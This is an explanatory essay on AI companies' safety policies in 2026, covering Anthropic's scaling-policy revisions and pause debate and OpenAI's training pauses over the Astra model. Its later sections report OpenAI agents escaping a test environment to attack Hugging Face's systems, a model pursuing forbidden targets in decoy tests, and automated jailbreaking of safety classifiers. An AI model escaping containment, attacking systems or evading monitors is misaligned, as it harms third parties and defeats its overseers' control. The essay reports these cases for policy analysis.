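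Anthropic can still choose to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment in other cases too. Anthropic said this only clarified a freedom it had always had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that the company would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Anthropic activated part of the policy in November 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). It later paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

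Williams and Freund could not tell from version 3.0 whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to keep one of its remaining unilateral promises, for example if attackers found a lasting way around the ASL-3 protections.

### Risk Reports and outside review

The new policy makes fewer promises to stop and relies more on disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. At a minimum, these internal models include any that do large-scale research without human involvement. If Anthropic starts using such a model between reports, it must publish a discussion of the model within 30 days of determining that it qualifies. Covering internal models fills a gap METR pointed out in 2025, when companies mostly reported on models they were about to release.

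For each kind of catastrophe, the report sets out the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards and the risk that remains. Anthropic must say whether it thinks it has crossed a threshold, whether it meets its own recommendation for the industry, and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. The first report, from February 2026, discusses the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier company.

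The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide whether development and deployment can continue. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the decision afterward, but they must approve the report themselves if a marginal risk argument "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models are more acceptable because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. In those cases, Anthropic must also describe its rivals' capabilities and safeguards, the benefits of staying at the frontier and its efforts to get governments to act.

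This gives the Trust more power than it had under the old exception, which only required the board to consult it. But the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls about how to apply the policy, so would probably be the first to decide whether the argument played a major role. Executives could avoid the extra approval by concluding that the absolute risk was low.

Version 3.0 requires outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version. A redaction is significant if it leaves a reasonable outside safety researcher unable to judge whether Anthropic's conclusions are right. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report meets this description. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see nearly everything. Anthropic asks them to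 publish their comments within 30 days, but it can continue without waiting for the comments and does not have to follow them.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. He thought almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remained. This is fair for the highest thresholds, though Anthropic did commit to keeping its existing weapons safeguards. After reading Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) for August, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that his initial skepticism about the reports had been wrong. Anthropic had disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have kept to itself, assuming it had not left out the worst.

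### Four revisions between April and July

Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times in less than five months. Much of this work went into defining when AI would count as having automated AI research. The promised delays and the mandatory outside reviews both depend on that definition.

Version 3.1, from April 2, gave two ways to cross the threshold. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI could double the rate of progress in AI capabilities, compared with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement.

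Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, made the second route harder. The rate of progress must now also be double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic had observed, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed significantly. Suppose the fastest such rate was ninefold a year, and progress would now have slowed to fourfold a year without AI but is sixteenfold with it. AI has doubled the rate, because two fourfold gains multiply to sixteenfold, and that could have been enough under version 3.1. Version 3.4 would require the equivalent of two ninefold gains in a year, which is 81-fold progress.

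Anthropic's reason was that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement. If AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may stay steady. This definition of runaway progress is reasonable, but it means a model could contribute enormously to research and still not count as highly capable, as long as it could not replace the whole research staff. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

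Version 3.3, from May 26, changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now crosses it if a well-funded team could carry a project from design to release using the model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. The earlier wording required only significant help, so a model must be more capable to meet this part of the new threshold. But the threshold now also covers weapons that could cause damage comparable to COVID-19, rather than only far more destructive ones.

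Version 3.2, from April 29, gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, and entitled it to regular briefings. This partly makes up for the narrow trigger in version 3.0, although the Trust has to decide to use its power. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public report, at least in general terms. But Anthropic now has to show the completely unredacted report to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, a change it explained by the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material. This leaves fewer employees able to notice if the public version omits something important. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current policy.

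### The Roadmap and its results by October 2026

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals, most of them with target dates. Anthropic says the goals are "not hard commitments", but that it will openly grade its progress and try not to lower goals merely because it cannot reach them. The Roadmap is meant to preserve the pressure the old policy put on staff to finish safeguards, without making a missed deadline a reason to stop development.

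By its own assessment, Anthropic had met most of the goals that had come due by October 19, 2026. *Previous goals* records their original wording and results, and Anthropic also lists the goals that remain.

| Goal | Target | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start unconventional security projects | April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Study how keeping customer data longer could help detect misuse | April 2026 | Met in March; Anthropic chose not to set a further public goal |
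| Publish policy proposals | July 2026 | Met, according to Anthropic |
| Explore research under extreme security | May 2026, later September | Broadly met, but without matching physical security |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | September 2026 | Broadly met |
| Check Claude's training and behavior against its published principles | October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
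| Find jailbreaks better than the bug bounties do | January 2027 | Met early |
| Automate investigations of attacks | January 2027 | Still open |
| Monitor all critical AI development | January 2027 | Still open |
| Raise security across the company | July 2027 | Still open |

The evidence is clearest for the jailbreak goal. Anthropic tested an automated system on eight questions from its bug bounties, against three generations of the classifiers that guard against biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

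The result for Claude's principles is more mixed. Anthropic kept them public and used them to assess its models. It also tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than it had planned. It reviewed a sample of training data, found nothing that its existing checks had missed, and stopped doing routine reviews. It then retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective. One advantage of the Roadmap is that the public can see Anthropic fell short, but the shortfall did not delay any model.

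The policy goal was easier to meet because Anthropic only had to publish a proposal, whether or not any government adopted it. Anthropic (2026) met the goal in June by publishing a framework for governments that would require developers to test their most capable models, bring in outside evaluators and disclose risks. In October, it added plans for two more proposals. The first, due in December, is about giving independent evaluators deeper access. The second, due in January 2027, is about how governments could limit the pace of AI development, though Anthropic may publish an explanation instead if it decides against making that proposal.

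Anthropic thought its models could plausibly automate AI research as early as the beginning of 2027, and it expected to have met most of its goals by then. But its broadest security goal was not due until July 2027. Under the old policy, a model that crossed the threshold before the required security was ready could have triggered a pause, whereas the Roadmap has no such consequence.

### Trust and the example for other companies

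Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment, but came to see it more favorably. They argued that Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and fall behind if it had to pause. It could keep the promise and use the competitor exception to avoid pausing, which would encourage it to understate how much its models added to the risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more information. They preferred the last choice because they thought honesty about the company's limits was better than a promise it would not keep.

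The new policy does not fully remove the temptation they describe. Anthropic can still justify a dangerous model by arguing that it adds little to the risk from others, although it now needs the Trust's approval if the argument matters enough. Anthropic also had honest alternatives to dropping the whole promise. Williams and Freund suggested that it could have committed to minimum spending or staffing for its Roadmap goals, or to board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of capability. It could have done either without waiting for its competitors.

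They also worried about the effect on other companies. Anthropic had hoped since 2023 that rivals would copy its safeguards, and many had modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. If the company that introduced the pause commitment now called such promises unrealistic, others might weaken their own, particularly their promises to delay deployment, without adding Risk Reports or public goals in return.

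Williams and Freund worried mainly that dropping the pause had made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a company that stopped work on a valuable model would credibly signal that it took the danger seriously, and might push governments and competitors to act. They did not expect the same reaction to a report in which a company called the risk unacceptably high and explained why it was going ahead.

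## Does competition defeat a pause by one company?

Anthropic blamed a collective action problem when it withdrew its promise to pause. In such a problem, each company does what seems sensible on its own, but together they get a result none of them wanted. Anthropic argued that a company that stops alone hands the lead to less careful developers. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

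The argument that competition defeats a pause by one company assumes that rivals carry on when one company stops, that the company then loses influence over how AI develops, and that its influence was making AI safer. If rivals would slow down too, or if the company's influence wasn't making AI safer, a lone pause might still reduce the risk.

Holden Karnofsky defended the premise about rivals in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, seven months before the policy changed. He said many people in the industry do not believe in the risks, and some might accept them for a chance at the most successful business of all time. He expected such people to call it "awesome" if Anthropic dropped out, because that would improve their chances of winning and help them recruit. He thought AI progress would slow somewhat, since some skilled people would no longer be working on it. But he predicted only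 a slight slowdown even if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies.

Later events only partly fit this account. OpenAI's chief scientist has warned against scaling at full speed for much longer, and OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, so at least one major rival takes the danger seriously. But OpenAI paused because of its own problems, which doesn't show that it would pause if a competitor did.

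How quickly a company loses influence depends on what it stops. If it pauses training but keeps selling its existing models, it keeps earning income until rivals make those models obsolete. One participant in an online discussion guessed that this would take six to twelve months at most. The company could also keep doing safety research on its existing models, which takes much less computing power than training new ones. But the findings might apply less and less to what its rivals were building.

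The premise that Anthropic's influence reduces risk is the hardest to check. Karnofsky, who has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, thinks a competitive company can develop cheap safety measures that others will copy. He compared this to the campaigns that persuaded food companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. He said those campaigns achieved more than attempts to change the law because the pledges cost companies little. But a pause is not cheap, so the comparison supports staying in the race only if cheap measures can remove much of the danger. The journalist Garrison Lovely, quoted by Mowshowitz, objected more broadly that a company that has decided the race is better with it in can never decide not to race. Without some limit, the premise would justify continuing however great the danger, as long as someone else looked worse.

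### A two-company game

A simple game illustrates when competition defeats a pause. Two equally capable companies each choose whether to pause or race. The figures below are invented and show how good each outcome is for the company making the choice.

| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| The company races | 4 | 1 |

The two companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. A company that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused.

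The 4 assumes that the winner gets to enjoy the prize. If alignment is hard, a company that races ahead alone may build the system that destroys it along with everyone else. Suppose this shared danger cuts the lone racer's gain from 4 to 2, and let q be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing then earns 3q on average, while racing earns 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Pausing is better when

3q > 1 + q, or q > 1/2

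Each company now does best by doing what it expects the other to do. If there is a 60 percent chance that the rival pauses, pausing earns 1.8 and racing earns 1.6. At 40 percent, pausing earns 1.2 and racing earns 1.4. Two companies that both want to pause may therefore still race because they don't trust each other.

The more companies there are, the harder it is to trust that all of them will pause. Suppose there are four rivals, and the pause fails if any one of them races. If each is 80 percent likely to pause, independently of the others, all four will pause only 41 percent of the time, and pausing is no longer worthwhile. Each would have to be about 84 percent likely to pause for it to be worthwhile.

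Suppose one company stops first and can prove it. In the prisoner's dilemma, its rival races, because racing gives it a payoff of 4 and stopping gives it 3. In the version with shared danger, the rival stops too, because stopping gives it 3 and racing gives it only 2. Competition therefore defeats a lone pause if rivals think they can win safely, but may not if they think the danger would reach them as well. Safety research can help by convincing rivals of the danger, which changes what they want to do.

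Karnofsky doesn't think either version describes the industry. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, he wrote that today's environment does not fit the prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close to the frontier would see a lone pause as an opportunity. But a rival in a prisoner's dilemma would see one too, so this doesn't rule the dilemma out. In the interview he made a stronger claim, that these companies would not slow down even if others did. Such a company might value a race at 3 and a general pause at only 2. It would then refuse a binding agreement to pause that both companies in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma would sign.

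### What promises, verification and law would change

A promise to pause changes the game only if a company loses something by breaking it, such as staff, customers or public trust. If that loss is b, a company that has promised to pause gets 4 − b in the prisoner's dilemma by racing against a rival that pauses, and 1 − b by racing against one that races. When b is more than 1, the company does better by keeping its word in both cases. But a rival that has promised nothing still does better by racing, which leaves the company that keeps its word with 0.

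A conditional promise avoids that problem. If a company promises to pause only when its rival does, it is penalized for breaking its word only when it races against a rival that has paused. With b at 2, the lone racer's gain falls from 4 to 2, the same as in the game with shared danger. Simeon Campos proposed a promise of this form in 2023, in which each company would follow its safety measures if all the other large labs did. The promises about competitors in Anthropic's new policy are much weaker. Karnofsky wrote in *responsible scaling policy v3* that they were meant to signal intentions, and that solving a coordination problem would take a different sort of mechanism.

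Verification lets each company see what the other is doing. If the danger is shared, that may be enough, because a company that can prove it has stopped gives its rival a reason to stop. In the prisoner's dilemma, verification helps only if a company can start again when it catches its rival cheating. Suppose the payoffs are monthly. A cheating rival gains 1 for every month it goes undetected (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 for every month of open racing that follows (1 instead of 3). Cheating benefits the rival only if it goes undetected for more than twice as long as the pause would have continued after detection. This protection is weaker if the pause has a known end date, since a rival could start cheating shortly before it, or if a lead can become decisive within a few months.

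A law can bind both companies at once, so neither has to pause alone. If regulators catch every violation, a fine of more than 1 for racing makes pausing the better choice for each company. If they catch only a quarter of violations, the fine has to be more than 4, which is more than the whole payoff from winning the race. A large enough fine would also restrain a company that prefers racing to a general pause, which no voluntary agreement could do. But if the rival is in a country without such a law, the company that obeys is again pausing alone.

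One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *responsible scaling policy v3* compared pause commitments to nuclear deterrence. A country threatens to retaliate to deter a first strike, even though retaliating after one would do it no good. The participant argued that a pause commitment everyone believed might likewise have kept the race from starting, so it shouldn't be judged by whether a pause looks wise once the race is under way. The participant wasn't sure that this would have worked. The comparison is flawed because retaliation hurts the attacker, whereas a lone pause raises the rival's payoff from 1 to 4. A company that wanted to deter racing would promise to pause as long as its rivals did and to race if they didn't.

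### The incentive not to declare a threshold

Karnofsky argued for RSP 3.0 less because of rivals than because of the old policy's effects inside Anthropic. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, mainly to work on the policy, and began pushing for the change the next month. The company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross the higher weapons and research thresholds within two years. People generally understood that Anthropic would then have to protect its model weights from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the business so severely that it amounted to a pause.

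Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have done the company extreme damage. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track, but he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

Karnofsky also thought the higher requirements had stopped motivating people. The ASL-3 goal of resisting jailbreaks had been hard but achievable, and it got teams across the company to cooperate on work that many of them would otherwise have put off. For the next level, staff could either try long shots that would probably waste their time or improve security gradually and hope the requirement didn't apply soon. He compared this to running a 5K, which he finishes faster when he aims for a personal record than when he aims for a world record. He expected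 the new Roadmap to work better because its goals were realistic, even though the only penalties for missing them were embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews.

A LessWrong commenter called aysja drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. The commenter argued that if the prospect of a pause pressured Anthropic to misrepresent the risk, that was a reason to doubt that the company could govern itself. In aysja's view, Anthropic had responded by removing the requirement to pause, which left it free to deploy very unsafe models. Karnofsky replied that he had meant psychological pressure, like people's reluctance to admit a mistake, and that this did not show a failure of governance. But psychological pressure can bias a judgment as much as an executive's order can, especially when the decision rests on staff opinion, as it did when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6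 against the research threshold.

The value of the change depends on how much a warning achieves when the company keeps going. Suppose that, under the old rules, a company would have admitted the danger of 30 out of 100 dangerous models and stopped work on all 30. Under the new rules, it would admit the danger of 90 but stop work on only 18. With these invented figures, the public gets 60 more warnings and 12 fewer stops. The change is worthwhile only if a stop is worth less than five times as much as a warning, so it is a bad trade if governments ignore the warnings.

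Anthropic could also have kept its commitment to pause and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky favors outside review but was wary of requiring it soon. Reviewers would see highly sensitive information, and the company could find their criticism hard to answer in public because of the authority it would carry. Independent reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends at the likely organizations and could become major donors to them. Williams and Freund wrote that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" until suitable organizations existed, and thought it could do more to help create them, for instance by committing to work with them.

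### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promise to pause, but still thought it had broken a promise that people relied on. He pointed out that the old policy's competitor exception applied when a careless rival was going ahead, whereas under the new policy Anthropic was willing to go first.

Much of the dispute is about what employees had told people. Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the policy, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company. Some had said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the weights from state-backed hackers. When a critic complained in 2023 that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. In the same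 discussion, *The security conditions could trigger a pause all on their own*, Hubinger saw a "reasonable chance" that the security commitments would lead to a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market probability was about zero.

Hubinger replied in 2026 that he had only been correcting a claim about what the policy said. He thought people should now put less faith in the approach, because his plan required governments to turn such policies into law and that had become extremely unlikely. Habryka answered that nobody has committed to anything if they can change the commitment whenever they like. He compared Anthropic to a website that promises never to share private messages, then uses its right to revise the privacy policy and shares them all.

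The text of the 2023 policy partly supports both men. It allowed for revisions, but it also used the words "commit to pause", which few readers would take to mean that the company could change its mind. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who considers the new policy an improvement, conceded that much of the early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were. Thomas called this poor judgment and accepted some of the blame. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in the complaints, but he had seen few specifics about who promised what and who had made important decisions because of those promises.

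Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh accused Anthropic of using the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas agreed that the commitments had played some role in recruitment, but said they were meant to make regulation more likely by showing that such rules could work.

According to Mowshowitz, essentially nobody thought Anthropic should pause only because it had said it would. Habryka called the old policy obviously unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wanted people to hold the company accountable. Karnofsky disliked the presumption that loosening a commitment is dishonorable, because it makes companies afraid to admit mistakes. Mowshowitz replied that public anger over loosened commitments is what enforces them. In the two-company game, that anger is a large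 part of b, the penalty for breaking a promise. If the public forgives every revision, companies can break promises without penalty. But if it punishes an open revision as harshly as a secret breach, companies will have less reason to be open.

Karnofsky also answered a number of practical objections.

| Objection | Karnofsky's reply |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could have waited until the last possible moment. | The old rules were distorting its work every day, and a late change would look much more like a race to the bottom. |
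| It could have kept the promise and used its competitor exception when necessary. | Nobody would have been alarmed, and rivals would have learned that companies can drop commitments when they become inconvenient. |
| It could have published Risk Reports and a Roadmap without dropping the pause. | Staff would have had two incompatible plans, and the reports would have been under pressure to find that the risk was low. |
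| It could have promised to pause only when a pause would help. | That depends on the politics and the evidence at the time, which nobody can specify well in advance. |
| Regulators will conclude that companies' safety standards are cheap talk. | They may also conclude that they can't leave safety to the companies, which is true. |
| Other companies could copy the policy and publish worthless reports. | Outsiders can compare the reports, and good ones put pressure on rivals to match them. |

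Karnofsky's answer about pausing only when it would help is his least satisfying. He has a private document describing circumstances in which he thinks a company should pause alone, and Habryka asked him to publish it. Publishing it would let outsiders see whether those circumstances had arisen, without committing Anthropic to anything.

Williams and Freund argued that if, as Anthropic said, collective action is the main problem and only strong rules can solve it, Anthropic should have been pressing for those rules harder than it was in early 2026. Anthropic's defenders in the LessWrong discussion said it already supported some regulation, funded political groups that favored it and opposed a moratorium on state AI laws. A critic answered that none of these measures would force a company to make the costly decisions it most wanted to avoid.

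Habryka thought the lesson applied well beyond Anthropic. He estimated that roughly 60 percent of the AI safety field's talent and funding had gone into conditional commitments and the tests they depended on. He wanted people to campaign instead for measures that would slow AI development immediately, such as liability for harms or a moratorium on new data centers. Others in the discussion thought he had overstated the share. Karnofsky replied that proposals for an immediate pause had made no progress, while testing models and adding safeguards had changed how companies behave. He also thought a global pause in 2023 would have come too early, because it would have prevented a lot of useful alignment research while removing almost no risk.

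### Whether a lone pause would be heard as an alarm

Williams and Freund suggested that even if rivals carried on, a pause by one company might persuade governments to stop them. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the industry needed a pause but that the company could not pause alone. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* said many people thought this sounded like lip service, but called the argument plausible.

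Karnofsky agreed that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but he expected that in the political environment of early 2026 it would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He also argued that the leader of a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. People may suspect that a company that has fallen behind wants a pause because it is losing.

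His main reason was that he expected a long period in which models would be neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. He doubted that Anthropic could persuade anyone else that its systems were dangerous anywhere near the time it first believed this itself. If it had promised to pause at that earlier point, its warning would lose its force before people were ready to listen.

How much a pause changes a government's view of the danger depends on whether the company has a reputation for raising false alarms. To use invented figures, suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a company's newest model is seriously dangerous. It believes the company would pause in half of the cases where the model is dangerous and in a tenth of the cases where it isn't. After a pause, the government should raise its estimate to about 56 percent. If it instead believes the company would pause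 in 40 percent of the harmless cases, it should raise its estimate only to about 24 percent.

The short story *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History* (April 2026) describes the optimistic outcome, in which several influential governments respond almost at once to a pause by Anthropic. It compares the pause to Apple halting iPhone production because of research linking smartphones to teenage suicide. The author wrote it to answer the claim that pausing alone would be foolish. When a reader objected that people would not believe a vague statement from the company without proof, the author accepted that a real pause by Anthropic would look different and explained that the story was about how the world would react.

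One reader's sketch in the discussion gives a more believable version of the alarm, though fiction is not evidence of how governments would behave. In the sketch, Anthropic first tries every fix it can think of, then asks outside evaluators to check the evidence, shows other labs that their models may have the same flaw, and brings a specific proposal to lawmakers. A company would have to prepare most of this before it stopped. The sketch also assumes that the evidence is clear by then, so it doesn't address Karnofsky's worry about a long period of doubt.

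The reaction to Anthropic's June statement gives his pessimism limited support. The Internet Governance Project dismissed the statement as a revival of the 2023 call for a pause, and remarked that humans were still around after three years of AI's spread. But Anthropic had only published an argument, which required little sacrifice. An actual pause would be harder to dismiss this way.

### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

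The most systematic evidence on whether AI companies keep their promises comes from an earlier set of voluntary commitments to the White House. Seven companies made these eight commitments in July 2023, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders try to break its models. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, using what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores and settled the others in discussion with the rest of the team.

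The average company scored 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 76.7 and Microsoft at 73.3. Apple, which signed last, scored 13.3 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. Most of the companies that made pause commitments are in the higher-scoring group.

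Scores varied even more between commitments.

| Commitment or indicator | Result |
|---|---|
| Describing what models can do | All 16 companies |
| Labeling AI-generated audio and images | 92.2% on average, partly because companies that make neither passed automatically |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% on average; eight companies scored zero |
| Sharing non-public safety information with government | Two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic |
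| Protecting model weights | 17% on average; eleven companies scored zero |

The paper also gives 22.9 percent as the average for protecting weights, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores. Five companies scored above zero and none scored above 66.7 percent, so the average could be at most 20.8 percent.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues counted only published evidence, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence. They may have had good reasons to keep quiet about security. The scores could also be too high, because a company got credit for a helpful step even if its other actions undermined that step. Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. For example, every company described its models' abilities, but the researchers point out that the market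 rewards this anyway.

None of the eight commitments required a company to stop training or to withhold a profitable model, so the study provides little direct evidence about promises that demanding. For those, critics have mostly offered examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that AI companies abandon demanding safety promises when the time comes to keep them, and he could recall only one partial exception. He was relying on memory rather than a systematic count, but Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause promise fits the pattern. Mowshowitz still gave Anthropic credit for standing up for its beliefs in a dispute with the US Department of War. He had more hope that a company would take a particular stand in the present than that it would keep a promise to take one later.

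## August to December 2026: companies stop training and delay releases

Events in the summer and fall of 2026 gave more direct evidence of whether companies will halt their own work. OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training twice and delayed a model called Astra. Anthropic announced a delay of its own on November 30.

### OpenAI's two-week pause in training

OpenAI began with a small pause in July, when it suspended the access it had given some staff to a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. Their use of the model had revealed failures that the company's tests had not caught. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, the company turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate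 every behavior, which is a problem for a policy that relies on a fixed set of tests to trigger a pause.

In the same month, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week later, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that the company then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a narrower, more secure way to run code, then checked each research job before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and earns rewards for good results.

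OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Staff used smaller runs to check the new safeguards and gather evidence that the models behaved as intended. The company restarted the large run on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1.

Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. OpenAI wrote that the new security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for the pause. It estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. With a fixed amount of computing power, that leaves room for about 83 percent as much monitored work (100 divided by 120). Over a year, the loss comes to about two months of such work, several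 times what is lost in a two-week stop. The overhead varies a lot from job to job, but the permanent safeguards may well set back work more than the pause did.

The attack caused this pause, and no capability threshold required it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, dates the start of the pause to late July, before OpenAI had any finding about Astra. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity, and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI had not rated any model "critical", the only level at which its Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop development, so its models could take part in a real attack without meeting the written condition for a halt. OpenAI seemed to recognize this problem, since it wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness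 Framework".

The attack also supports METR's 2025 warning that a model can be dangerous before its release. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which models used tools. It tested its safeguards after the attack and believed that those on its public products would have prevented it. If so, OpenAI's safeguards protected outsiders less well when it used these models itself than when its customers did.

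### Astra and the critical threshold

On August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, one of its upcoming models. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

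OpenAI paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. The rules included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection of the model's weights. Eleven days later, a significant number of jobs were still waiting. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the secure environments first, which was sensible because it needed safety research to end the delay.

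Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing down because its framework required it to. This is broadly right, since the framework says that once a model in development reaches the critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, even if it never plans to release the model. But in August OpenAI was not yet sure that Astra had reached that level, so it acted somewhat earlier than the framework required.

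In another respect, the halt was more lenient than many readers of the framework's promise to "halt further development" would have expected. OpenAI announced its stricter controls together with the finding, and treated work that met them as safe to continue. The halt therefore applied job by job, and OpenAI, which wanted to train the model, wrote the standard that each job had to meet.

By September 1, OpenAI had resolved its doubt and rated Astra critical. The model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also produced working attacks on a browser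 and an operating system that were both well protected.

This evidence is much more direct than the biology results that had left Anthropic and OpenAI unsure about their models in 2025. An evaluator can carry out a complete cyberattack on its own computers without hurting anyone, which nobody can do with a biological weapon. OpenAI went from suspicion to a firm finding in less than four weeks. A conditional pause should work better for dangers that people can test this way, though cyberattacks are probably unusual in that respect.

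OpenAI announced the critical rating and its conclusion that Astra was safe enough to release in the same post. Its case rested on several layers of protection:

| Protection | Evidence OpenAI gave |
|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Respecting limits without being watched by a blocking system | In decoy tests modeled on the July attack, Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did |
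| Monitoring | Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions, and automatically stop work that may be unauthorized |
| Limited access | Only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber abilities at first |

Astra failed to refuse about one in twelve of the requests in the first test, so OpenAI was relying on the other layers to catch them. The decoy result is impressive, but a model that recognized the decoys would also have left them alone. OpenAI ran both sets of tests itself, and its leadership made the final decision.

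Astra is still the clearest case in 2026 of a conditional pause working roughly as its designers intended. OpenAI had published the threshold beforehand, and when its tests raised an alarm, it slowed development and release while it built safeguards. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. But the model already existed when the alarm came, too late to prevent a dangerous model from being built. OpenAI could only limit how people used the model and what the model itself did, and protect it from theft.

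### The halt from September 20 to October 1

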